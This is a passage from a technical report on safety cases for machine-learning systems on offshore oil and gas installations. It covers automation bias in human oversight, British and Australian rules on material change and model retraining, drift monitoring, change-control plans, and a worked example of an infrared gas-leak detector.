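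Formal verification can reduce P, but it has taken too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI could reduce this work by writing the proofs. A conventional program checks each step of such a proof, so engineers would not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

A monitor that only compares a few readings with fixed limits is a good candidate for proof, because its program is short and simple. A proof might establish that, for every possible sequence of readings, the monitor hands over within one control cycle of the pressure passing 70 bar. That guarantee would not depend on which mistakes the model makes, so it would still hold after retraining, unlike the simulated car's braking record. Engineers would still have to show that 70 bar is the right limit, that the old logic can recover from there, and that the sensor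 is correct. In the numerical example, cutting P from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the total only from 0.012 to 0.0102, because the shared sensor is still there.

### AI inside a safety function

Besides the simple logic of offshore safety functions, Markussen and colleagues give another reason to expect little AI in them soon. Safety standards impose such strict rules on how the software in a safety function is developed that analysts treat its dangerous failures as negligible beside hardware failures, and engineers are not required to calculate how often it will fail. The rules also cover the operating system, communication protocols and drivers. Engineers who train a model on data do not specify its behaviour as these rules require, so they have little basis for assuming that its dangerous failures are negligible.

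An extra shutdown trigger is easier to defend. Suppose that in one area only a person can start a shutdown after a gas leak, and that they fail to act in time on 1 leak in 10, HSE's typical figure for a well-designed system. The company adds a camera that detects 80 per cent of leaks and can also start the shutdown. If the two fail independently, they both miss only 1 leak in 50. If the person relies on the same camera's pictures, fog could make both miss the same leak, and in the worst case they would still both miss 1 leak in 10.

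If the company takes no credit for the camera in its risk figures, it does not have to prove the larger benefit. It then has to show that the camera cannot block a shutdown that a person starts, and that false alarms will not stop the plant too often. Requiring a conventional gas detector to confirm each alert would reduce false shutdowns, but the camera could then no longer shut the plant down for a leak the detectors miss.

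## Relying on people to intervene

Much of the protection around an AI system still depends on a person taking action. If automated drilling software overlooks a kick, for example, the driller may have to close the blowout preventer, the stack of large valves that seals the well. Companies often call this "human oversight" and count it as a barrier. Chambers and colleagues report that respondents to HSE's survey listed human approval of safety-critical outputs among their precautions. Respondents also listed over-reliance, loss of skill and fatigue from too many alerts among the risks of AI, and all three would weaken that barrier.

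### The parts of the claim

The claim that the driller will step in when the automation fails combines several smaller claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The driller can tell that something is wrong | Trials in which the software makes errors without warning |
| There is enough time to act | Measured response times, compared with how fast the well becomes dangerous |
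| The driller understands the well and can choose the right action | Trials that require a diagnosis as well as a reaction |
| The driller has the authority and the controls | Written authority to stop the operation; tests of the manual controls while the software is running |
| The driller stays practised | Logs of manual drilling and simulator sessions; trials repeated over the years |

The driller succeeds on any one occasion only if the first four claims all hold. If each holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the driller succeeds 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of the time. The driller then fails nearly 1 time in 5, almost twice HSE's typical figure of 1 in 10 for a person in a well-designed system. To reach 1 in 10, each claim would have to hold more than 97 per cent of the time. Lack of practice makes all four less likely to hold.

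### Noticing that something is wrong

According to Markussen and colleagues in DNV's review for Havtil, people understand a system less well and monitor it less reliably as it becomes more capable and complex. They have little reason to check software that is nearly always right, so they lose track of what the process is doing. When the software does fail, they have to work out the state of the plant while trying to rescue it. Some people end up as "button pushers" who approve whatever the system proposes. Small deviations are especially hard to spot and can be dangerous where safety margins are narrow.

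Offshore crews already face this problem with dynamic positioning. Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues describe the working conditions as "99% boredom and 1% panic". Because the system is complex and very reliable, its operators understand less of what it is doing. They may also have only a short time to recover if the vessel drifts.

The display may not help crews intervene. During an audit, the oil company Vår Energi told the regulator, Havtil, that it expected crews to watch its automated drilling systems and step in when needed. Havtil wrote in its report that earlier audits had found several situations in which automated drilling systems did not present information in a way that let the crew step in effectively when the automation failed.

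Drillers also have a lot of other equipment to watch. Embergsrud (2026), in *Rapport om alarmhåndteringssystemer i borekabin*, reviewed the alarm systems in 42 drillers' cabins on the Norwegian shelf for Havtil. Some cabins had up to five complex control systems, and some had up to eight monitoring systems, which came from different suppliers and were poorly integrated. Only 24 per cent of the cabins used a tool to analyse how many alarms the drillers had to handle. Without such a tool, a company would struggle to show that a driller could pick out an important alarm from the rest.

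Even attentive users may not notice that a model performs badly overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis-detection model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The model missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall error rate. A driller working on one well at a time would have the same difficulty, so the dutyholder needs to count errors across all its wells.

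### Over-reliance on automated advice

HSE's ThinkSHARP project has not yet produced results on cognitive offloading, the habit of relying on a tool for part of one's thinking. For now, the most useful measurements come from medicine, where researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it.

Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

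The absence of an alert can mislead people too. In another study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent with the AI. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in ten. The AI and the reader would both miss 2.9 per cent of cancers if the reader stayed as alert as when working alone, and 6.1 per cent at the lower detection rate.

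The effect is sometimes smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the consequences worse but did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase.

Training may not be enough to stop people from being misled by incorrect AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language model advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given the model's normal advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

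A dutyholder cannot apply these figures directly to a drilling rig. In the radiology experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of a product in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. But the experiments are a strong reason not to assume that a qualified person will catch the AI's errors, and the effect varies so much between tasks that a company needs to measure it on its own tasks.

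### Why the AI's output is not an independent check

The radiologists could look at the mammogram, but a person who sees only the AI's output has nothing to compare it with. Suppose a control room worker sees a list of alerts from a leak camera, but no pictures or gas readings. When the camera misses a leak, the list looks the same as if there were no leak. If the camera misses 1 leak in 10, the camera and the worker together also miss 1 in 10, however alert the worker is.

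Now suppose the worker also has readings from separate gas detectors, which reveal 60 per cent of the leaks the camera misses, and acts on nine out of ten of those. The camera and the worker together then miss 0.1 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or 4.6 per cent, of leaks. The improvement comes entirely from the separate readings. Similarly, someone who reviews an AI's instructions for isolating a pump needs the piping drawings, because a draft that omits a valve may look complete.

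Markussen and colleagues describe two ways to give people information that is independent of the AI. People can compare the AI's advice with that of a system that doesn't use AI, or they can look at measurements from the process itself. Interpreting raw measurements requires deep insight into the process, which the researchers consider far more valuable in most cases than insight into how the AI works. But the measurements may not be fully independent, since one software fault can affect both them and the AI.

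Many designers add explanations of the AI's reasoning. Markussen and colleagues recommend this for systems that give safety-critical advice, because it helps people understand when the system will work and when it won't. But Sánchez warns that explanations produced after the fact can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Either way, a safety case should not count an explanation as an independent check, because it comes from the same AI system.

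### Time, understanding and controls

A driller who notices a problem still has to solve it in time, and the average response time is a poor guide to whether they will. Suppose a well becomes dangerous four minutes after a kick begins. If drillers take three minutes on average to close it in, and their response times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one minute, about 1 in 6 responses will be too late. The dutyholder therefore needs to know the whole range of response times, including the slowest.

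Havtil has found weaknesses in crews' understanding and in their freedom to act. *Oppfølging av automatiserte operasjoner* (Teigen, 2024) presents findings from the regulator's audits of automated drilling for the oil company Equinor. In several operations, the consequences of a corrective command could be difficult to foresee or understand. The threshold for switching to manual was high because automatic operation was the default wherever possible. Some training had also taken place before the software and its displays were finished, when the system did not yet work as intended. Under these conditions, crews might hesitate to take over even if they had the formal authority to do so.

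### Staying in practice

Sánchez found only one study that directly measured whether doctors lose skill after using AI. It covered 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for growths in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the figure fell to 22.4 per cent for examinations done without AI. Differences between the patients or the seasons could account for some of the fall.

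A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7 per cent of examinations before that period and 30.0 per cent after it. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31 per cent after adjustment for other factors. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. The Norwegian result therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate less likely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

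Drillers could lose more skill than these doctors did, because automated drilling takes over much of the manual work, whereas the doctors kept examining patients by hand throughout. Embergsrud found that few drilling contractors had their own simulators for internal training, although several required external courses that often used simulators.

One remedy is to keep people involved in the task. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role*, which covers electricity networks, railways and air traffic, argues that people are unsuited to monitoring AI and should take an active part in the work. For example, a driller could estimate the flow from the well before seeing the software's estimate. Markussen and colleagues also recommend bringing people back into the decisions. This reduces the labour that automation saves, and a company would still have to test whether it makes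 drillers better at catching errors.

### Testing the claim

The most direct test is to insert errors into the AI's output in a simulator and see what the crew does. The hazard study provides the errors to use, such as a missed kick, a late warning or a warning about the wrong pipe. The software should first work correctly for long enough for the crew to trust it, as in the radiology experiment. An error should then appear unannounced during ordinary work. If errors come every few minutes, the crew will be much more watchful than on a real shift.

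Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, show how to measure an operator's response to a failure. They asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, the automatic control of pressure in a tank failed after 60 seconds. They measured the time until the participant switched the nitrogen valve to manual, until the participant last adjusted the valve, and until the low-pressure alarm cleared. A dutyholder could compare the time until the alarm clears with the time available before an accident.

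A company that tests its crews only on an easy fault could miss a serious weakness. In the experiment, one group had a system that filtered out less important alarms, and another did not. Their error rates hardly differed in the two easier scenarios, but the group with the filter made fewer errors in the hardest one, which produced a flood of alarms. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between the groups, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

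A trial should also include work without the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested decisions in simulated medical emergencies with no AI, with information from an AI, and with information plus recommendations, some deliberately wrong. The researchers told participants that the system could make mistakes but not how often. A similar trial with drillers could show whether adding a recommendation helps more than the information alone.

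The formula for failure-free tests also applies to people. To support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that drillers fail no more than 1 time in 10, 29 drillers would each have to deal successfully with one unexpected error. If the company decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs 46 drillers. Each test needs a different driller, because drillers differ and anyone who has seen one planted error will look for the next. A single rig has too few drillers, so the company would have to combine results from similar rigs or make a weaker claim about its crew.

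Finally, analysts carry out a staffing analysis to check that somebody is free to respond. They list every task that a failure creates, how long each takes and who does it. Suppose one person in a remote control room looks after three platforms, each of which needs an intervention twice a day for 30 minutes. If these needs arise independently, there is about an 8 per cent chance that another platform will need an intervention while that person is busy with the first. A storm or a faulty software update could mean that all three need one at once. Embergsrud reports that companies typically could not document the analyses of working conditions in the drillers' cabins that would support such staffing decisions.

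### Comparison with present practice

A company can still have good reasons to automate work. Automation can keep people out of danger, for instance when a drone inspects a flare stack that somebody would otherwise have to climb. Havtil's audit report on Vår Energi notes that automated drilling can reduce risk, because crews can plan and carry out operations more consistently and software can analyse more information faster. People working without AI also make mistakes, as the permit and handover failures on Piper Alpha showed. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI.

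The best evidence that AI can help comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with nearly 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two people read each image, the standard method. It also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The doctors therefore did better with the AI, even if they sometimes relied on it too much.

The fair comparison is between the whole new arrangement and the one it would replace. Suppose drillers working by hand respond too late to 1 kick in 20. New software misses 1 in 50, and the driller, who is now less alert, catches only half of those. The driller is a poor barrier, but the total failure rate is 1 in 100, five times better than before. If the company assumed that the driller would catch nine out of ten of the missed kicks, it would wrongly claim a failure rate of 1 in 500 in its safety case.

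To make this comparison, the company has to know how well its crews perform now. Many companies don't know this, and most of the rigs Embergsrud reviewed did not collect alarm data to measure the load on their drillers. The simulator trial without AI can provide a baseline. The comparison should also include what people do informally, since a worker on patrol may smell gas that nobody sent them to look for. Even if the new arrangement proves safer, the company still has to apply the ALARP test to further improvements, such as a clearer display.

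For some wells, there is no present practice to compare with. Havtil's *Automation and autonomous systems* points out that automation can make previously undrillable formations drillable. If a well can be drilled only because software controls the pressure more precisely than a person can, the driller cannot take over and continue by hand. The manual response must then be simpler, such as stopping and closing in the well, and the dutyholder must show that this is safe at every stage of the operation.

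## Keeping the case valid when the model or the plant changes

Even thorough tests of a company's model, safeguards and crew may no longer be valid a year later if the supplier has updated the model or the wells have begun to produce more sand. British and Australian law both require the company to keep its safety case up to date, but neither country's rules specify whether retraining a model counts as a change to the installation.

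### Material change and thorough review in Britain

A dutyholder must revise its safety case when an installation changes materially. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, the dutyholder must normally submit the revision at least three months in advance, and it takes effect only once the regulator has accepted it.

Companies have often struggled to decide which changes are material. HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011), written for the earlier 2005 regulations, calls a change material if it is likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. The change only has to merit a review of the risk controls, even if the company then leaves them unchanged. HSE's examples include new technology, new risk controls and a major change of contractor. The current official guidance applies much the same test,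 which the industry body OEUK quotes when introducing *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*. OEUK rates example changes on a five-point scale from "Yes" to "No". The company first decides whether a change is material, and HSE can challenge that decision.

The five-yearly thorough review is a separate duty. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that a material change between reviews does not restart the five-year period, because the regulator assesses only the parts of the case that cover the change. According to HSE's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), reviewers should examine the basic assumptions of the case, along with modifications, test records and new knowledge. HSE suggests that at least the team leader should not routinely revise the case.

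The company sends the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing a thorough review. The regulator may use the summary to plan inspections but does not assess or accept the review, so the company is largely checking its own work. HSE warns that a thorough review should not replace monitoring the case between reviews.

### Australia's triggers

In Australia, the company must submit a revised case every five years, and the regulator accepts or rejects it. NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) says the company should revisit its earlier assumptions and provide evidence of what it has learned about them, which could include how often each safety function was needed and how often devices failed. Under the old rules, every accepted revision had its own five-year deadline, so many small technical revisions came up for unnecessary review. The Minister for Resources' *Replacement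 Explanatory Statement* says the new regulations, made in 2024 and in force since 12 June 2025, correct this by using a single five-year cycle that starts when the regulator first accepts the case.

Some events require a revision sooner, including a modification that the case does not adequately address, a significant change to the safety management system, technical knowledge that has become outdated, and a significant increase in risk, even one that built up in small steps. The 2024 regulations also explicitly require a revision after the loss or removal of a control that the case identifies as critical to safety. NOPSEMA gives the example of a company that permanently disables an unreliable isolation valve on the seabed. The requirement does not apply while the control is out of service for testing, if the company has stopped the related activity, or if NOPSEMA agrees in writing.

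Companies handle smaller changes, such as replacing a fire pump with an identical one, through management of change, their internal procedure for assessing and approving modifications. A replacement that only looks identical can be dangerous. NOPSEMA illustrates this with an accident in which a crane's hoist motor failed as it lowered a 50-tonne piece of equipment. The load dropped about a metre, and a part that broke loose killed a crew member. A week earlier, someone had fitted a motor of the wrong size, which looked like the old one and fitted in the same place.

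### Five changes and what the rules require

Using an existing model for a new purpose is the clearest example of a change that requires a revised safety case. Suppose a company installed a leak camera to advise the crew and now wants to remove some fixed gas detectors because the camera covers the same area. In Australia, removing the detectors triggers a revision if the safety case identifies them as critical to safety. In Britain, the removal would almost certainly count as a material change because it alters a major hazard control.

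Replacing a sensor only sometimes requires a revision of the safety case. The company can handle an identical replacement camera through management of change. A different type of camera may give a sharper picture, but one unlike the images the leak detection model was trained on. Under HSE's inspection guide, reviewers should consider changes in the type of fire and gas detector and their effect on the size of leak that can be found. Reviewers will therefore look at the new camera within five years, but the guide doesn't settle whether the company needs acceptance before installing it. If tests show that the new camera misses leaks the safety case relies on it to detect, the company should treat the change as material.

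**Retraining on new data** is harder to classify. The equipment looks the same afterwards, and the company may regard retraining as maintenance. But a retrained model can respond differently to any image, so it is not a like-for-like replacement until tests show that it performs at least as well. On a natural reading of HSE's test, retraining a model that is a major hazard control warrants a new review, but no rule clearly states this.

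**A supplier's silent update** may change the model just as much without the company knowing. The Australian trigger for modifications applies when the company "proposes" one, and here it has proposed nothing. The company may still be breaking the law, because both countries prohibit operating contrary to important parts of the accepted case, and the case may specify the old version. Australia makes this a strict liability offence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the company knew. The sensible remedy is a contract that forbids unannounced updates, backed by technical measures that block them.

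**An ageing plant** can make a model wrong without any deliberate change. If sand starts to wear valves faster, for example, the test intervals that a maintenance model recommends become too long. Australian law clearly requires a revision once the accumulated increase in risk is significant, and British law requires one when "appropriate", but somebody first has to notice the change. It is also unclear whether a camera counts as a "lost" control in Australia if its detection rate falls from 95 to 80 per cent of leaks. HSE (2025) lists failure to comply with the safety case, "particularly in late life", among the industry's shortcomings, so a company should not assume that its ordinary procedures will catch gradual changes.

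### Records, limits and drift

To keep the case current, the company first has to know what is running. Its records should link each version of the model to its training data, test report, software, camera settings and alarm threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, can make the system miss more leaks even if the model stays the same. A computer can calculate a digital fingerprint of all these files every day and compare it with the fingerprint of the accepted version.

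This does not work if the supplier runs the model on its own computers. The company can instead send the model the same 200 stored clips every day and compare the scores. If the model normally gives identical scores for identical clips, any difference reveals a change, but matching scores do not prove that nothing has changed.

The assumptions in the case also need measurable limits. The crew cannot check for "normal visibility", but if the limit is "at least 200 metres on the deck's visibility meter", they know when to send a patrol. Each limit needs a named person or instrument to measure it.

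Drift detection looks for gradual changes that no single limit would reveal. One common method sorts data into groups and compares each group's share in the original data, p, with its share now, q. It then adds up, over all groups,

(q − p) × ln(q / p)

The index is zero if the shares have not changed. Suppose that 50 per cent of the camera's original images were bright, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent dark. After a change in the platform's lighting, 30 per cent are bright, 30 per cent medium and 40 per cent dark. The index is then 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. Engineers can investigate once the index exceeds a value they chose beforehand.

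The index measures how much the images have changed, not whether the camera misses more leaks. It can also miss the changes that matter most. Leaks appear in very few images, so the index would hardly change if a new well produced gas that looked different on camera. The company therefore needs measures that test its safety claims more directly.

### Indicators for particular claims

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators. Each one measures whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. Many are leading indicators, which can give warning before an accident happens. A general figure such as "days since the last incident" cannot show which part of the argument has failed. For a leak camera, the indicators might look like this:

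| Claim | Indicator | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew relies on the camera only in visibility of at least 200 metres | Minutes of reliance below 200 metres | Any | Send a patrol and find out why nobody did so earlier |
| The camera detects 95% of sizeable leaks within 20 seconds | Misses in ten staged releases a month | Three | Stop relying on the camera |
| The crew notices 95% of alerts within ten seconds | Share noticed in time each quarter | Below 95% | Review staffing and the display |
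| The camera raises no more than one false alarm a week | False alarms in four weeks | Ten | Look for a cause, such as a new steam vent |
| The accepted version is running | Daily fingerprint check | Any mismatch | Restore the accepted version |

The limits have to allow for chance. If the camera's true average is one false alarm a week, the chance of ten or more in four weeks is less than 1 per cent, so ten would be good reason to investigate.

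### When to stop, and how to go back

The company should decide when it will stop relying on the model before there is any pressure to keep production going. Under the rule in the second row of the table, it stops if the camera misses three or more of ten staged releases in a month. If the camera still misses only 5 per cent of leaks, the company would stop needlessly about once in seven years. If the miss rate has risen to 30 per cent, the rule has a 62 per cent chance of revealing the problem in the first month and an 85 per cent chance within two.

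A limit of two misses would reveal the same problem in the first month 85 per cent of the time, but would cause a needless stop about once a year. This stricter limit is sensible where the crew has little other protection and a patrol can easily take over from the camera.

In Australia, stopping the camera could require the company to revise its safety case if the case identifies the camera as critical to safety. The Minister for Resources describes an exception for a temporary loss, but the regulation that NOPSEMA reproduces contains no such general exception. The company should therefore describe the temporary replacement in its safety case and ask NOPSEMA in advance how it would treat a stop.

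Restoring the previous model is often the quickest remedy after a bad update. To do this safely, the company has to keep the old model with its matching software, settings and threshold, and practise switching back to it. It also has to check that the old model still suits the plant. If the company replaced the camera when it updated the model, the old model may never have been trained or tested on images from the new camera. The crew then needs a way to work without either version, such as patrols and fixed detectors.

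### Approving changes in advance

A company that retrained its model every month and sought British acceptance each time would normally have trained two or three newer versions before it could use the first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices avoid this delay with a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes when it first applies for approval, and can then make them without a new application. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022.

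According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts. In the first, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. In the second, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. In the third, the maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. FDA (2025) reissued the guidance in August with the same basic structure.

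One of FDA's invented examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms and release the new version if it detects almost as many emergencies as the original. If the retrained model also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the maker needs a new application before it can advertise that ability. In another example, the plan lets software for examining skin run on new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but it does not cover a heat-sensing camera.

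The FDA expects makers to compare each new version with both the original and the previous version, so that many small losses don't add up. If a company allowed a leak camera's detection rate to fall by 1 percentage point with each update, ten updates could take it from 95 per cent to 85 per cent without any single update failing.

If a version fails its tests because of the change, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version. A maker that departs from its plan can have the device seized or face a court order.

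### Whether an offshore regulator could accept a change plan

A change plan for a leak camera might allow the company to retrain the model twice a year on new footage from the same platform. The type of camera and the way the crew uses the alerts would have to stay the same. Each new version would have to match both the original and current versions by day, at night and in fog, and then run alongside the current one for a month. The independent verifier would check the results before the company switched. Any other change would go to the regulator in the usual way.

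Australian law seems to leave room for this. It requires companies to revise the safety case only for modifications that the case does not adequately address, and NOPSEMA tells companies to define in the case which changes they may make themselves. However, the Minister for Resources says management of change is no substitute for formal acceptance of a long-term or permanent change, and retraining a model would normally be a permanent change. The company would have to argue that NOPSEMA accepted the change when it accepted the plan.

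In Britain, one could similarly argue that if the regulator accepted a case containing the plan, an update that followed the plan would leave the basis of acceptance unchanged. HSE would have to agree, and explicit guidance would be safer than relying on this interpretation. The plan would also be as enforceable as the other safety procedures in an accepted case.

The American experience offers limited reassurance. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers were not using change plans, which the researchers called a "missed opportunity". Low use also leaves less evidence about how well the plans work. A medical device maker can often collect results from many hospitals, whereas an offshore company may have only a few leaks to learn from.

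A regulator could start with the least dangerous changes. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects sites to classify modifications by their safety significance, considering their possible consequences and novelty. Under that approach, an offshore regulator could reasonably accept a change plan for a camera that supplements working gas detectors. It should be much slower to accept one for a model whose failure would leave the crew unprotected.

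### Too few true outcomes

This monitoring depends on finding out when the model was wrong. Suppose a platform has four sizeable leaks a year and its camera's miss rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. The camera would still have a 12 per cent chance of detecting all 20 leaks over the next five years, compared with 36 per cent at the original miss rate. A perfect record would therefore not show that the camera was as good as before. The record would also omit any leaks that nobody noticed.

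Other outcomes become known only later. If a model predicts that a corroded pipe will last three more years, the company may have to wait that long to find out whether the prediction was right. It could inspect a random tenth of the pipes that, according to the model, can wait, and compare their condition with the predictions. Staged releases provide a similar check on the camera. Both methods cost money and find some kinds of error better than others, but without them the company would be monitoring only the model's inputs and would not know whether its answers were still right.

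### Changes that outrun independent review

Frequent updates may also leave independent verifiers too little time to check them. A platform with five models, each updated monthly, would have 60 updates a year. If each took a verifier five working days to check, the total would be 300 days, more than one person's working year. HSE (2025) already reports that offshore verification often confirms only that the company did its checks, not that the equipment is in good condition. A verifier with 60 updates to check would be under even more pressure to limit the work in this way.

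Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsuitable version will pass by luck. If each unsuitable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the results are independent, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A change plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require fresh test data after a failure.

The simplest solution is to update less often. With one update a year for each of the five models, the verifier would need 25 days. A fixed model gradually matches the plant less well, but the indicators can show when an earlier update is worthwhile. If the company discovers a dangerous blind spot between updates, it can stop relying on the model and use patrols or conventional detectors until someone independent has checked the replacement.

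## A worked safety case for a learned gas-leak detector

Suppose a company runs a small gas platform in the British North Sea that normally has nobody on board. A crew watches it from a control room on shore, and a team of four flies out to inspect it 12 times a year, 45 minutes each way. Fixed detectors shut the platform down automatically if enough gas reaches them. The company now adds a detector with an infrared camera, several microphones and a trained model that recognises leaks from the pictures and sound. Its alerts go to the control room, where somebody decides whether to shut the platform down. The platform and its figures are imaginary, except for figures attributed to a source.

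The company expects 0.1 sizeable gas leaks a year. It believes the fixed detectors miss 1 leak in 100 and the new detector 1 in 10. The leak rate is plausible. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) lists 67 hydrocarbon releases on British installations in 2025, down from 92 in 2024. Nineteen were significant, 48 minor and none major. Spread across the roughly 320 installations that moved to the 2015 regulations, these releases average about 0.2 per installation a year, including 0.06 significant ones. A small platform would probably have fewer because it has less equipment that could leak.

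### The argument

The company's first draft might look like this, with the evidence indented under the claim it supports:

```
TOP CLAIM  With the new detector added, no more than 1 sizeable gas
leak in 1,000 goes undetected.
    OPERATING CONDITIONS  Normal production; leaks of at least 0.1 kg
    a second; visibility of at least 200 metres; all fixed detectors
    working; 12 inspection visits a year.

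CLAIM 1 (PLANT)  The fixed detectors miss no more than 1 leak
    in 100.
        EVIDENCE  The detectors responded in 99.5% of routine tests.
        DEFEATER A  The tests deliver gas directly to the detector,
        but gas from a real leak may never reach it.

CLAIM 2 (PLANT)  The new detector cannot stop the fixed detectors
    from shutting down the platform.
        EVIDENCE  Wiring drawings; shutdown tests with the new
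        detector switched off and with it sending false signals.

Claim 3, a component-level claim, is that the new detector misses no more than 1 in 10 of the leaks that the fixed detectors miss. The evidence is that it detected all 29 releases in a staged trial. Defeater B is that the fixed detectors also detected all 29, so the trial did not test the new detector on any release that they missed.

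CLAIM 4 (CREW)  The control room shuts the platform down within
    five minutes of a real alert, and allows no flights there until it
    has explained every alert.
        EVIDENCE  Response times in unannounced trials and flight
        clearance records

    CLAIM 5 (CHANGE)  If the new detector gets worse, the company
    finds out within about a month and stops relying on it.
        EVIDENCE  Test releases and lens checks on every visit; a
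        daily check of the model version; a written rule for stopping.
```

The limit of 0.1 kilograms a second comes from Norwegian practice. Okoh's *Gas Detection for Offshore Application* gives it as the typical leak rate at which detectors in naturally ventilated areas should raise a warning. Claim 2 keeps the fixed detectors in charge of the automatic shutdown. HSE's *Acoustic leak detection* recommends that sound detectors supplement a platform's existing gas detectors rather than replace them.

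Claim 4 covers flights because a team could otherwise land in a cloud of gas. For platforms without a permanent crew, the Norwegian rules that Okoh describes call for gas detection around the helicopter deck and a warning light visible from a safe distance.

### How shared failures reduce the benefit

With the fixed detectors alone, the company expects 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001 undetected leaks a year, or one in 1,000 years. If the two systems fail independently, both miss 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 of leaks. The company would then expect one undetected leak in 10,000 years, a tenth of the rate without the new detector. The top claim depends on this calculation.

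However, both systems may miss the same leak. According to Okoh, sound detectors are unsuitable for low-pressure leaks. Infrared cameras suit only large leaks, and they work badly in heavy fog or rain, or when the gas contrasts poorly with the background. In heavy rain, a low-pressure leak could therefore be too quiet for the microphones and invisible to the camera, while its gas drifts away from the fixed detectors.

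If the new detector misses half of the leaks that the fixed detectors miss, both miss 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 leak in 200. An undetected leak then happens once in 2,000 years, so adding the new detector halves the rate of undetected leaks rather than cutting it tenfold.

The new detector's overall score would hardly reveal the problem. If it misses half of the 1 per cent of leaks that the fixed detectors miss, and 9.6 per cent of all the others, its total miss rate is still 10 per cent. A trial with 100 randomly chosen leaks would include only about one that the fixed detectors miss.

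### What fixed detectors catch in practice

Defeater A is also serious. Havtil (2026) reports that gas detectors on 73 Norwegian installations failed an average of 0.5 per cent of their routine tests in 2025, well within the industry norm of 1 per cent. But these tests show only that a detector responds once gas has reached it.

Fixed gas detectors perform much worse on real leaks than in experiments. Hilditch and McNay, in *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates*, examined records of 2,619 gas releases on British installations between 1992 and 2015. Fixed detectors caught 51.5 per cent of the releases and only 63.8 per cent of the major ones, compared with 97 per cent in experiments in a simulated offshore module. HSE puts the detection rate for real releases at 65 per cent, and Okoh cites research that found a rate of about 56 per cent.

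HSE explains that gas has to reach a detector in a high enough concentration, which may not happen on an open, windy deck. Detector position probably matters too. Hilditch and McNay studied 27 detector layouts on 18 British platforms. Only 12 used the recommended approach, which places detectors about 5 metres apart so that a dangerous cloud cannot form between them. Only five of those covered at least 80 per cent of the area. Many other layouts put one or two detectors beside each piece of equipment.

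Leaving out the minor leaks raises the detection rate only to 55.5 per cent, so Hilditch and McNay found little support for the common industry view that the rate is low because of small leaks the detectors were never meant to find. Oddly, nearly all the significant leaks that the detectors caught had lasted more than 90 minutes, and Hilditch and McNay suspect that reporting practices may have affected the results. The database also contains only reported leaks. People or other instruments must have found the ones that the gas detectors missed, and for most of the year nobody is on this platform to do so.

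The company cannot easily work out a better figure for its own platform. HSE's *Fixed flammable gas detector systems on offshore installations* says that the performance of a whole network of detectors is difficult to assess. The company must therefore drop Claim 1 and should repeat its calculation with a miss rate of 48.5 per cent. If the new detector still misses only 1 leak in 10 overall, it can miss at most about a fifth of the leaks that the fixed detectors miss. The first row of the table uses the earlier assumption of one half, and the second row uses this worst case.

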